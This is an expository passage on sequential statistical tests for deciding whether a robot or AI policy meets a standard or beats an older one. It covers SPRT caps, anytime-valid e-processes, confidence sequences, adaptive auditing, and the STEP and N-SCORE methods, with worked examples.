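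The problem covers two alternatives, both with unknown average results. The tester decides which one to try next, when to stop and which to adopt. Every trial costs the same, this cost is small compared with the value at stake, and the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ are known or estimated early in the test. In the limit where results arrive as a continuous stream with normally distributed noise, Adusumilli finds a closed-form solution:

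- Divide the trials between the alternatives in proportion to σ₁ and σ₀, without reacting to the results.
- Stop when n × |difference in average results| ≥ 0.536·σ·(σB/2c)^(1/3), where n is the total number of trials, σ = σ₁ + σ₀, and B is the value of one unit of difference in average results.
- Adopt the alternative with the better average.

For two policies with success rates near 85%, σ is about 0.71. If a difference of ten percentage points is worth $1 million, B is $10 million. At $10 per trial, the threshold is 27. The tester would stop after about 270 trials in total if the observed rates differed by ten points, and after about 540 if they differed by five.

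Under this rule, a wrong choice becomes less likely as the true difference between the policies grows. For a difference of ten points, the normal approximation gives a probability of about one in 40,000. Regret is highest at a difference of 1.1 points, where the test takes about 1,300 trials on average and picks the worse policy about 23% of the time. Reducing that error rate would cost more in trials than it saved, even though the rate would look unacceptable in a conventional test. Each mistake costs about $110,000, compared with $1,000,000 at a difference of ten points. The error rate at the worst-case difference is about 23% for any trial cost and any σ, because the worst-case difference changes with them.

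In this worst case, stopping early takes 40% fewer observations on average than a fixed-size test with the same expected loss from wrong choices. In simulated website tests with yes-or-no outcomes, the worst regret was close to the theoretical limit even at 1,000 observations, the smallest scale plotted.

The threshold is constant because the test is designed for the worst case. Adusumilli contrasts it with earlier work that used a normally distributed prior, under which the threshold changes over time. Under that prior, a long tie suggests that the two alternatives are nearly equal and the test should end. The worst-case prior fixes the size of the difference, so a long tie is just noise and the test continues as if from the beginning. The theorem does not give thresholds for judging a single policy against a fixed standard such as 80%, where only one success rate is unknown.

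### Who supplies the numbers

The tester can measure c, and D follows from p0 and p1, but the prior and the loss have to come from elsewhere. A developer's record of earlier policies, trained and tested in a similar way, is a reasonable source for the prior, although the developer has an interest in the verdict. The loss should come from those who would bear it or be accountable for it, such as the operator or a regulator. They don't need to agree on an exact figure, because the length of the test grows only with the logarithm of L. Raising L tenfold adds 62 trials, or $620.

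A stronger objection is that some losses have no price. If a robot can injure someone, putting a figure on L seems to imply that savings on trials could offset the injury. A common alternative is to fix the tolerance directly and then find the cheapest test that meets it. This changes who makes the decision, but the tolerance still implies a price. Naghshvar and Javidi describe L as the multiplier attached to a limit on the error probability, so each limit corresponds to some loss. In the running example, with trials at $10, a tolerance of 5% is the best choice only if a wrong acceptance costs about $5,400, so anyone who defends 5% for a dangerous machine should be willing to defend that figure too.

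The objection has more force when the loss has no upper limit. Blackwell and colleagues assumed a known, bounded loss on their opening page, which Parmigiani reproduces. As L grows without limit, ε\* falls to zero and the recommended test never ends. The formula then cannot guide the decision, and it may be safer to restrict what the policy can do, so that a wrong acceptance does less harm.

### Caps and inconclusive tests

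A budget is usually a hard limit. Suppose the tester in the running example can run at most 100 trials. The SPRT often reaches no decision by then, so the tester needs to know how likely this is and what to do if it happens.

Causey's trial-by-trial method gives the exact answer, and here it is simplest to count orderings first. Let f(r, s) be the number of orderings of r rewards and s punishments that reach those counts without stopping earlier. The last trial was either a reward or a punishment, so

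f(r, s) = f(r − 1, s) + f(r, s − 1),

where any term for a point at which the test has already stopped is zero. The calculation starts from f(0, 0) = 1 and continues until r + s = 100. For example, a policy with two punishments is accepted at its 31st reward. There are 496 orderings that end this way, but in 186 of them the test would already have accepted the policy, which leaves 310.

Multiplying each count by p^r q^s turns it into a probability, so one set of counts serves for every success rate. For the 310 orderings the result is 11.8% at p = 0.90 and 1.2% at p = 0.80. Adding up the points where the test accepts, and those still undecided at trial 100, gives the complete picture:

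| True success rate | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.4% | 77.2% | 14.4% |
| 0.85 | 36.2% | 32.3% | 31.5% |
| 0.90 | 83.8% | 3.3% | 12.8% |

The cap reduces the rates of both kinds of wrong verdict, one from 9.7% to 8.4% and the other from 3.9% to 3.3%, because some tests that would have ended in a wrong verdict now end without one. It also shortens the average test from about 57 trials to 52 for the better policy, and from 59 to 53 for the worse one.

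If the tester must choose between accepting and rejecting, the undecided tests have to go somewhere:

| Treatment of undecided tests | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Report as inconclusive | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| Reject all | 8.4% | 16.2% |
| Accept all | 22.8% | 3.3% |
| Accept with at least 86 rewards | 11.8% | 7.1% |
| Accept with at least 87 rewards | 9.8% | 10.3% |

None of the forced verdicts meets both error limits. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule limited to 100 trials can beat the best fixed 100-trial test. With wrong acceptance limited to 10%, that test still fails to accept 5.9% of policies with p = 0.90. The only remedies are a larger budget, looser tolerances or a third verdict.

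"Inconclusive" is therefore a useful verdict, and the tester should allow for it before the test begins. It is most common for policies in the middle of the gap, where neither accepting nor rejecting would be clearly right. If more money becomes available, the tester can resume at trial 101 with the existing score, and the whole test is then an ordinary SPRT with its original error probabilities. Where an unsafe policy could do serious harm, a policy with an inconclusive result should stay out of use in the meantime, so 16.2% of good policies are not adopted within the first 100 trials.

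With a hard deadline, there is also no benefit to finishing early. Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) show in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* that with normally distributed results, the best test for a deadline never decides before the last observation. With success-or-failure results it can stop sooner, but it stays cautious until the deadline is near. They suggest letting the value of a verdict decay gradually instead, in proportion to e^(−t/T) after t trials. The constant strategy they derive for this case favors early acceptance, but if T is less than 1/D (about 27 trials in the running example), it never accepts some good policies, however long the test runs.

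### The rules compared

The next table applies the rules described so far to the running example, starting with the two accept-only rules from Kuang and Leung. Among the rules that always reach a verdict and meet both error limits, the SPRT has the shortest average test at both success rates, but it has no maximum length. Capping it at 100 trials leaves 13% of the better policies and 14% of the worse ones without a verdict. The rule in the last row always reaches a verdict within 100 trials, but it takes much longer on average and exceeds the 5% limit on wrong rejection.

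| Rule | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection | E[N], p = 0.90 | E[N], p = 0.80 | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at 93 rewards in total | 100% | 0% | 103 | 116 | No limit |
| Accept at 20 rewards in a row | 100% | 0% | 72 | 429 | No limit |
| First to 5 rewards or 5 punishments | 98% | 0.1% | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Give up at a tie, otherwise accept after 109 trials | 60% | 20% | 88 | 66 | 109 |
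| Fixed 109 trials, accept with 93 rewards | 9.9% | 4.3% | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Accept at 93rd reward, reject at 17th punishment | 9.9% | 4.3% | 103 | 84 | 109 |
| Accept at 29 in a row, reject at 63rd punishment | 9.3% | 4.8% | 193 | 300 | 1,827 |
| SPRT | 9.7% | 3.9% | 57 | 59 | No limit |
| SPRT capped at 100, with inconclusive verdicts | 8.4% | 3.3% | 52 | 53 | 100 |
| Accept at 86th reward, reject at 15th punishment | 8.0% | 7.3% | 95 | 74 | 100 |

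## Stopping at any time, and using graded scores

Many testers follow none of these rules. They run some trials, compute an ordinary p-value or confidence interval, and run more trials if the result isn't convincing. The p-value here is the probability that a policy with success rate p0 would do at least as well as the policy under test. Its guarantee holds only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance. A tester who checks after every trial and stops at the first good value is more likely to get one by chance.

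### What repeated looks do to the error

Suppose that the tester in the running example computes an exact p-value against p0 = 0.80 after every trial and accepts as soon as it is 10% or less. Eleven straight rewards are enough, because 0.8¹¹ is 8.6%. A policy with one punishment passes at trial 18, and one with two punishments at trial 25. Counting the orderings that reach each of these points for the first time gives the chance that a policy with p = 0.80 has passed:

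| Trials run so far | Wrong acceptance |
|---|---|
| 11 | 8.6% |
| 25 | 16.7% |
| 50 | 21.9% |
| 109 | 30.4% |

Checking the results only once, at trial 109, would give a 9.9% probability of a false verdict. Checking after every trial triples that probability, and it keeps growing if the test continues. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that it tends to one under this strategy.

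Even a few looks at the data can raise a test's error rate well above its nominal level. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 tests of a fair coin, with looks after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses and a nominal error of 5%. The tests wrongly declared the coin biased 16.5% of the time. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a medical trial with 20 looks and a nominal error of 2.5%, and found an actual error of 14.8%. Stopping instead once the treatment had a 97.5% posterior probability of being better still gave an error of 13.5%.

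If the tester sets the number of looks in advance, a *group-sequential* test corrects the error by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Pocock's version uses the same critical value every time. With five looks and a two-sided error rate of 5%, the result must lie at least 2.41 standard errors from the null value, instead of the usual 1.96. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the recorded results of 206 vision-language models on 31 benchmarks, with a look after every 100 examples. Stopping once the score was known to within ±2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. The same framework can also stop a test when a model's score is clearly above or below a threshold, or when a worthwhile difference has become unlikely.

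### Confidence intervals that lose their guarantee

Stopping when an interval is narrow enough breaks the guarantee of an ordinary interval, even though, unlike stopping when the result is good, it favours neither verdict. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in software that estimates the reliability of a modelled system by running random simulations. The paper calls a method *sound* if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as promised, whatever that value is.

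Even with a fixed number of runs, the textbook normal-approximation interval and the Wilson interval reach their stated coverage only on average over all possible success rates, so at some rates they miss the true rate too often. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees its stated coverage for a fixed number of runs. It loses that guarantee if the tester recomputes it after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. The interval is narrower when the observed rate is near 0 or 1, so the test tends to stop when the observed rate is, by chance, closer to 0 or 1 than the true rate.

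Budde and colleagues recommend calculating the number of runs beforehand when estimating a probability. The Clopper–Pearson interval is widest when half the runs succeed, so a number of runs that is enough in that case is enough for any success rate. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 under the simpler Okamoto bound, which several tools use. A tester can also allot part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate and use it to choose a smaller second sample. For a verdict against a threshold, Budde and colleagues suggest the SPRT, which is sound if the tester accepts its indifference region.

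Expected rewards are harder to bound because the scores can have any distribution. If every score lies between known limits a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sound interval. With n runs and a permitted error probability of δ, its half-width is (b − a)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), even if the scores vary little. For a fixed number of runs, Budde and colleagues prefer the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores can be from the true one. The tester gets a lower limit for the mean by resetting the highest scores, a fraction √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of all runs, to a, and an upper limit by instead resetting the same fraction of lowest scores to b.

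Suppose 100 runs all score 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 95% confidence, DKW limits the gap between the observed and true fractions of scores at or below any value to 13.6 percentage points. This puts the true mean between 0.778 and 0.914, while Hoeffding's inequality puts it above 0.764. The DKW interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and can be as little as half as wide.

The experiments covered 44 combinations of model and property, with 1,000 runs per interval and 5,000 repetitions. At a nominal 95%, the normal interval's coverage was significantly too low in 10 of the 44 cases. When that interval was recomputed until it was narrow enough, coverage was too low in 16 cases, and in the worst case the interval contained the true value only 72% of the time. Coverage was never too low with Hoeffding or DKW, but when the experiments fixed the precision instead of the number of runs, Hoeffding's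 method exceeded a ten-minute limit in 39 cases. In a survey of existing tools, ten could set their own number of runs when estimating a probability, and only two of those used a sound method by default.

### Building an evidence process

A tester who wants to look after every trial, with no schedule and no maximum, needs a different kind of score. Let x be the result of a trial on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the fraction of dishes that the robot places correctly. The standard p0 = 0.80 now applies to the average score. Starting from 1, the tester multiplies a running product by

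1 + λ(x − p0)

after each trial, and accepts the policy when the product reaches 1/α. The number λ sets how strongly a score moves the product. The tester may change it during the test but must fix each value before seeing the score it applies to. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe the product as a gambler's wealth: someone who bets repeatedly that the average exceeds p0, at fair odds, should not get rich if it doesn't.

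With pass-or-fail results and λ = 0.625, the product is the SPRT's likelihood ratio from the running example. The new formula also gives a value to every score between 0 and 1. Here are seven trials with λ = 0.625:

| Trial | Score | Factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.063 | 1.195 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.125 | 1.345 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.750 | 1.009 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.125 | 1.135 |
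| 6 | 0.9 | 1.063 | 1.206 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1.000 | 1.206 |

The threshold is 1/0.10 = 10, so the test continues. If the same seven scores kept repeating, the policy would pass at trial 80.

The error bound has a short proof. Suppose that the policy's average score is at most p0 on every trial, whatever the earlier results were. Then the average factor is at most 1 for any λ of zero or more, and the expected product never rises above its starting value of 1. Stopping early does not change this, because a tester who stops leaves the product where it is, just as choosing λ = 0 for every later trial would. Let the tester stop on reaching 1/α, or at trial M if that comes first. The product is never negative, and it is at least 1/α in every test that ends in acceptance, so

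1 ≥ E[final product] ≥ (1/α)·P(accept by trial M).

The probability of wrong acceptance is therefore at most α. This holds for every M, so it also holds for a test with no cap. This is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. An *evidence process*, or e-process, is a running score whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time if the hypothesis under test is true. The tester can look at it at any time, stop for any reason, or extend a test past its planned end.

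The proof works only if the tester chooses λ before seeing the score. Otherwise, the tester could set λ = 0 after each bad result, and the product would never fall.

A tester can also get an interval that allows stopping at any time by computing a separate product for each possible average m, with m in place of p0, and keeping the values of m whose products have stayed below 1/α. The result is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with probability at least 1 − α. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas split the starting stake between bets that the true average is above m and bets that it is below m, so that the interval excludes averages that are too high as well as too low.

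Graded scores measure how much of a task a robot completes on average, rather than how often it finishes. A robot that always places 85% of the dishes averages 0.85 but never finishes a rack. If an unfinished rack is worthless to the user, the tester should keep to pass or fail. When partial success has value, graded scores usually shorten the test, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found when comparing robot policies on the same recorded runs.

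### Choosing λ

Testing a good policy takes a number of trials roughly equal to ln(1/α) divided by the average logarithm of the factor, which replaces D as the information per trial. The best λ depends on how the scores vary. The next table compares two policies that both average 0.90. Policy A scores 1 in 90% of trials and 0 in the rest, while policy B scores 1.0 in half of trials and 0.8 in the other half.

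| λ | Trials to accept A | Trials to accept B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 79 |
| 0.625 | 63 | 39 |
| 1.0 | 730 | 25 |
| 1.2 | Product tends to shrink | 21 |

For policy B, a large λ is best because the scores never fall below 0.80. A large λ works badly for policy A. At λ = 1.2, a single zero cuts the product to 4% of its value, and it takes 15 perfect scores to recover. A poor λ lengthens the test but does not affect the limit on wrong acceptance. In Sokolova and Sokolov's trial, the test detected a real effect 72% of the time with the best λ and 12% of the time with one about a third as large, and the error stayed below its limit throughout.

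Since λ may depend on earlier scores, the tester can learn it during the test. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest estimating the variance σ² from past scores and, for trial t, using

λ = √(2·ln(2/α)/(σ²·t·ln(t + 1))),

but never more than c/p0, with c equal to 1/2 or 3/4. A steadier policy then gets a larger λ. With c = 1/2 the ceiling is 0.625 in the running example, and no single score can do worse than halve the product.

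One can also average several products with different values of λ, and the average is still an evidence process. The average of three products is at least a third of the largest, so it reaches 10 no later than the largest reaches 30. For policy A, this means at most about 30 extra trials.

### Why scores need limits

If a score could be −10, the factor at λ = 0.625 would be negative and the proof would fail. Losses with no limit would be a problem for any formula, because a disaster too rare to appear in the test can still dominate the average.

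Budde and colleagues describe the reverse of this problem, in which about one run in 1,000 accounts for all of the expected reward. A test of 500 runs has a 39% chance of including at least one such run, and without one, the data don't show that such runs exist. The nominal 95% normal interval contained the true mean in about 39% of their tests.

To accept a policy, the tester must show that its average score is high, which only requires knowing the lowest possible score, because an unexpectedly high score would only raise the average. Rejecting a policy means showing that the average is low, so the tester needs to know the highest possible score. Budde and colleagues consider rewards that have a minimum of zero but no maximum, and give a sound lower limit for the mean, which approaches the true value as runs accumulate, but no upper limit.

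The tester converts a score x between a and b to the 0-to-1 scale with (x − a)/(b − a). The limits a and b must come from the task or the scoring system, not from the scores seen so far. Setting them much wider than the usual range of scores means the test needs more trials, because ordinary results then fall in a narrow part of the scale and each one changes the product very little.

### Rejecting with a second process

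The product above can accept a policy but never reject it, since a low value may only mean that the evidence has yet to arrive. To reject, the tester runs a second product on the same trials, with factors

1 + λ′(p1 − x),

and rejects when it reaches 1/β, which is 20 in the running example. If the policy's average is at least p1, the expected product is at most 1, so Ville's inequality limits wrong rejection to β. For pass-or-fail results, λ′ = 10/9 makes this product the reciprocal of the first one. The pair is then the SPRT with slightly wider thresholds, as in Fischer and Ramdas's guaranteed version.

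With graded scores, both products can grow at the same time. After the seven trials in the table, the first is 1.206 and the second is 1.214, because the average score of 0.857 lies between the two standards. Acceptance shows that the policy's true average is above 0.80, and rejection shows that it is below 0.90. If the true average is between 0.80 and 0.90, both conclusions are correct, and the verdict depends on which product reaches its threshold first.

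Sokolova and Sokolov simulated trials of a treatment that improved the response rate by 3 percentage points, when the smallest worthwhile improvement was 10. A reverse process of this kind stopped 53.5% of the trials for futility, compared with 14.2% for a rule that stopped only once the confidence sequence excluded a 10-point improvement. Part of the difference arises because the reverse process had an error limit of 10%, while the confidence sequence had a limit of 5% split between its two ends.

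### The price of stopping at any time

A simple way to get a valid interval at every trial is to spread the permitted error δ over all the trials. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives trial n the share 6δ/(π²n²), which adds up to δ over infinitely many trials, and applies Hoeffding's inequality at each one. In the running example, if a policy's observed rate stayed at exactly 90%, this method would need 850 trials to show that the policy beats 80%, compared with about 63 for the evidence process.

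When the tester knows the maximum number of trials in advance, even a well-chosen evidence process accepts fewer good policies within that maximum than a fixed test does. With λ = 0.625, it accepts 85% of policies with p = 0.90 within 109 trials, while the fixed 109-trial test accepts 95.7%. The threshold of 10 keeps the probability of wrong acceptance by that point to at most a tenth of that 85%, or 8.5%, which is below the permitted error. The tester can use the rest of the permitted error by continuing past 109 trials, which the fixed test does not allow.

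Sokolova and Sokolov found a similar gap. They simulated trials with response rates of 45% and 30%, up to 200 patients in each group and 20 looks at the data. The evidence process detected the difference in 72.3% of the trials, and a group-sequential test detected it in 86.1%.

They also report that the order reverses when the trial checks after every pair of patients, with power of 75% for the evidence process and 10% for the group-sequential test. That comparison is faulty. The group-sequential test had a false-positive rate of 4.3%, not the intended 2.5%, and both of its figures match the chance that the first two treated patients respond and the first two controls do not (4.4% without an effect, 9.9% with one). When that happens, the estimated variance is zero and the test statistic is infinite, so the test rejects at any threshold. The average length of 180.2 pairs is also what results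 if a tenth of the trials stop at the second pair and the rest run to the end. A normal approximation puts the power of a correctly set boundary of this shape at about 86%, even with a look after every pair. Being free to continue without a maximum reduces power, and a tester with a firm cap has little reason to accept that loss.

The extra testing needed to allow stopping at any time matters less when most systems are far from the threshold. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used anytime-valid methods to decide which of 395 language models belonged in the top three on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Stopping each model's evaluation once it was clear whether that model belonged took 6.2% of the full evaluation. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, the figure was 31%.

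### Audits that choose their own cases

The proof of Ville's inequality requires only that the average score at each trial, given everything that came before, be on the wrong side of the standard. The trials don't have to be alike, so a tester may choose the next case based on earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, do this to search for failure modes, which they define as groups of inputs that each make up at least a given share of use (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold.

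One evidence process tests the claim that no failure mode exists. If the claim is true, every group the auditor picks meets the threshold, so no search strategy can make the product grow on average. A second process tests the claim that the auditor has found a failing group by trial m and stays with failing groups from then on. This process starts at trial m because, as Zhou and colleagues prove, no valid test of the second claim can do better than guessing before then. The system passes if the second process's product reaches 1/α.

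The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated answers. All four versions of the system were accurate in biology and physics, but three were weak in chemistry. Each method ran 100 times with at most 250 observations. An auditor given the location of the weakness needed about 15 to 25 observations to detect it. The automated auditors that had to find the weakness needed more, but they detected it far more often than fixed sampling plans did.

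The second experiment used real output from a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. The adaptive auditor had no category labels, but it concentrated on the weak categories and detected the failure with fewer observations than the other methods without prior knowledge.

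A pass means much less than a detected failure. Fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a failure mode because they didn't find it. Formally, a pass shows only that at some point after trial m the auditor was testing a group that met the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system only in the limit of large m, and only if the auditor is sure to find any failure mode eventually. Both experiments used automated auditors, so they don't show how well the method works with human ones.

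### Monitoring a policy through another policy's trials

Sometimes the tester cannot run the new policy and must estimate its value from trials of a different one. Bongers, of the Dutch research institute CWI, described a confidence sequence for this problem in 2026. In repeated tests on Gridworld, a small game in which a player moves between squares, an ordinary confidence interval became more likely to have missed the true value at least once as data accumulated, while the confidence sequence's miss rate stayed within its limit.

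That guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it is approximate and improves as the sample grows, so it is weakest early on, when stopping would save the most. The full paper was still in progress, and results from one small game are weak evidence about harder tasks. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses Waudby-Smith and colleagues' confidence sequences, which are exact at every sample size. But it covers a simpler setting, in which each trial is a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1.

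## Comparing a new policy with an old one

A developer who has retrained a robot often has no fixed standard and just wants to know whether the new policy is better than the old one. The obvious experiment is to run both policies and stop once one is clearly ahead. This takes several times as many trials as testing one policy against a standard of 80% success, because the tester has to estimate two success rates instead of one.

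### Two unknown success rates

Suppose the old policy succeeds 80% of the time and the new one 90%. The tester allows a 10% chance of declaring the new policy better when the two are equal, and a 5% chance of missing the improvement. After n trials of each policy, the difference between their numbers of rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5√n at these rates, and of 0.505√n if both rates are 85%. The normal approximation used for the running example then requires

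1.282 × 0.505√n + 1.645 × 0.5√n = 0.1n,

which gives about 216 trials of each policy, or 432 in total. Against a fixed standard, the same approximation gave 101. The random variation of the two policies adds up, which roughly doubles n, and the tester then has to run n trials twice. If the old policy has a long record under the same conditions, the tester can treat its rate as known and go back to the cheaper test.

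The error limit is also harder to guarantee. Against a fixed standard, the tester only had to check wrong acceptance at p0. Now the limit has to hold for any success rate that two equal policies might share. Suppose the tester runs each policy 50 times and declares the new one better if it earns at least five more rewards. The tester will be wrong in 18% of tests if both policies succeed half the time, but in only 2% if both succeed 95% of the time, because their results then vary less. In a good rule, the required lead therefore depends on how often the two policies succeed.

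A likelihood ratio can do this if the tester has two particular rates in mind. To look for an improvement from 80% to 90%, the tester runs both policies once at each step and compares that hypothesis with one in which both succeed 85% of the time:

| Result of one trial of each policy | Ratio multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Only the new policy earns a reward | 1.412 |
| Both earn a reward | 0.997 |
| Neither earns a reward | 0.889 |
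| Only the old policy earns a reward | 0.627 |

If both policies have the same success rate p, the average factor is (1 + u)(1 − u) = 1 − u², where u = 0.392(p − 0.85). This is never more than 1, so the same ratio limits the error whatever the value of p. It also limits the error if the new policy is worse. Accepting the new policy when the ratio reaches 10 limits the chance of wrongly accepting it to 10%.

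The information per step is 0.0199, so the test takes about ln 10/0.0199 ≈ 116 trials of each policy, compared with 63 trials of one policy when testing against a fixed standard. If the true rates differ from 80% and 90%, the error limit still holds, but the test can take much longer.

### STEP: choosing the stopping points in advance

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that does not require the tester to guess the two rates. It works with pass-or-fail results and a cap on the number of steps. At each step the tester runs both policies once. The state of the test consists of three numbers: the old policy's total reward, the new policy's total reward and the number of steps so far.

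STEP computes before the test begins which states should end it. The risk of declaring the new policy better in a given state is the probability that two equal policies would reach that state. STEP spreads the permitted error over the steps up to the cap. Snyder and colleagues divide it equally, so with a limit of 5% and a cap of 50 steps, each step makes another 0.1% available.

At each step, the computer solves a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the probabilities of stopping in each state. The computer makes their sum as large as possible while keeping the total risk so far within the budget released so far, and it checks this limit for about 100 possible values of the shared success rate. It then calculates how probable each surviving state is at the next step, much as in Causey's trial-by-trial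 method, and solves the next programme. In some states the solution is to stop with a probability between 0 and 1, so the tester needs a random number to decide whether to stop.

Suppose the new policy earns a reward in each of its first five trials and the old policy earns none. If both policies have the same success rate p, this happens with probability (p(1 − p))⁵, which is at most 1/1,024. That is just under 0.1%, so one step's share of the budget covers the risk of stopping there. With a cap of 500, each step releases only 0.01%, and one share doesn't cover the risk until the new policy leads seven to zero. A higher cap therefore delays the earliest verdicts.

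Running the same procedure with the policies swapped lets the tester declare the old policy better. If the tester reaches the cap without declaring either policy better, the comparison is inconclusive. If the policies are equal and the chance of wrongly declaring a winner is limited to 5% in each direction, at least 90% of tests end this way.

Maximising the number of stopping states is only a proxy for minimising the expected number of trials, because some states are far more likely than others. Snyder and colleagues say dividing the budget better might improve the test. They base their claim that STEP is nearly optimal on a comparison with a likelihood ratio test that is given the true rates in advance.

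### What STEP saves

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to recorded robot trials and compared it with two other sequential methods. One is an evidence process for pairs of success rates, which needs no cap. The other is a test by the statistician Tze Leung Lai, which has a cap but treats the average results as normally distributed. The table gives the number of trials of each policy before a verdict:

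| Task | Success rates | Cap | STEP | Evidence process | Lai's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56%, 92% | 50 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Fold a towel | 56%, 92% | 500 | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 68%, 76% | 100 | None | None | None |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8%, 39% | 500 | 36 | 33 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40%, 56% | 500 | 131 | 192 | 125 |
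| Stack a cube (simulated) | 0%, 3% | 500 | 225 | 329 | 417 |

In the towel task, the two policies were an early and a late version from the same training run. The experimenters had run each policy 50 times, and STEP would have needed fewer than half of those trials. All three methods do well when the gap is this large. The cap does not affect the evidence process, but raising it from 50 to 500 increased STEP's average from 18.9 trials to 28.3 over 400 simulated sequences with the same success rates.

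On the carrot task, the published robot model OpenVLA had a success rate eight percentage points higher than Octo, another published model, after 100 trials each. None of the methods could distinguish this difference from chance. If the observed rates were the true ones, even a test given those rates would need around 500 trials of each model for an 80% chance of a conclusive result. The inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence that the models are equal, since 100 trials of each would usually fail to detect a real eight-point improvement.

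Across three simulated tasks comparing a smaller and a larger version of Octo, STEP needed 392 trials of each version, compared with 554 for the evidence process and 578 for Lai's test. Most of this advantage comes from stacking cubes, where the normal approximation is poor because both success rates are close to zero. It also depends partly on the order in which the results arrived. Averaged over 400 simulated sequences, the totals were 499, 606 and 672, so STEP needed 18% fewer trials than the evidence process, rather than 29% fewer. The better version still failed to stack the cubes 97% of the time, so a policy can win a comparison and still perform poorly.

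Snyder and colleagues wanted to show that the smaller version was better on all three tasks. They tested each task at a 1% error limit and added these up to an overall limit of 3%. This claim doesn't require adding the limits. If it is false, the smaller version is no better on at least one task, and a wrong verdict requires an error on that task, which has a probability of at most 1%. They could have tested each task at 3% and finished sooner. Adding the limits is right if the tester wants to report each task separately and avoid even one false claim.

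### N-SCORE: betting on the difference in scores

STEP cannot use graded scores, and its error guarantee stops at the cap. N-SCORE, which *Beyond Binary Success* introduced in 2026, removes both restrictions. It is an evidence process for comparisons. At each step the tester runs both policies once, scores them between 0 and 1, and updates a running product that starts at 1:

new product = old product × [1 + λ(new policy's score − old policy's score)].

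The tester declares the new policy better when the product reaches 1/α. If the new policy's average score is no higher than the old one's, each factor averages at most 1 for any λ from 0 to 1, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of wrongly declaring the new policy better to at most α.

With pass-or-fail scores, the product changes only when exactly one policy succeeds, which happens in 26% of steps for success rates of 90% and 80%. Ignoring the other steps adds very few trials. With the best λ, 0.385, the test takes about 117 trials of each policy at a 10% error limit, compared with 116 for the likelihood ratio.

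The best λ is unknown, so N-SCORE estimates it from earlier scores. It sorts each policy's scores into bins, treats the observed frequencies as the true ones, and picks the λ that would make the logarithm of the product grow fastest. A larger λ raises the product more when the new policy wins, but it also shrinks the product more when scores swing randomly. For example, a win followed by an equally large loss leaves the policies level but multiplies the product by 1 − λ²d², where d is the difference in scores. The bins affect only the choice of λ, and the product is calculated from the exact scores.

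STEP remained the fastest method on simulated pass-or-fail results, averaging 95 trials of each policy against 118 for N-SCORE. N-SCORE's average rose to 122 when it used 100 bins, even though every score was 0 or 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's confidence sequence, applied to the score differences, averaged 225 trials. It detected only 59% of the ten-point improvements within 1,000 trials, while the other methods detected about 96%.

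Graded scores made a much bigger difference. *Beyond Binary Success* reanalysed recorded trials from an earlier robotics study, LBM 1.0, which compared policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned with policies trained from scratch on one. The study had scored each trial both as pass or fail and by the share of subtasks completed. For the simulated tasks, the trials of each policy were:

| Task | STEP, pass or fail | N-SCORE, pass or fail | N-SCORE, partial credit |
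|---|---|---|---|
| Dump vegetables | 154 | Unresolved | 38 |
| Put away container | 169 | Unresolved | 33 |
| Put away fruit | 40 | 46 | 10 |
| Separate fruit | 77 | 98 | 18 |
| Turn object upside down | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Total for both policies | 1,280 | 1,488 | 598 |

The totals count each unresolved comparison at its cap of 200 trials per policy, so the last task adds 400 trials to every column. Without it, the comparison is 198 trials against 880. Almost all of the saving comes from partial-credit scoring rather than the method, since the Waudby-Smith and Ramdas approach needed only 604 trials with partial credit. On the real robots, that approach needed 260 trials, slightly fewer than N-SCORE's 286, while STEP needed 376 with pass-or-fail scores.

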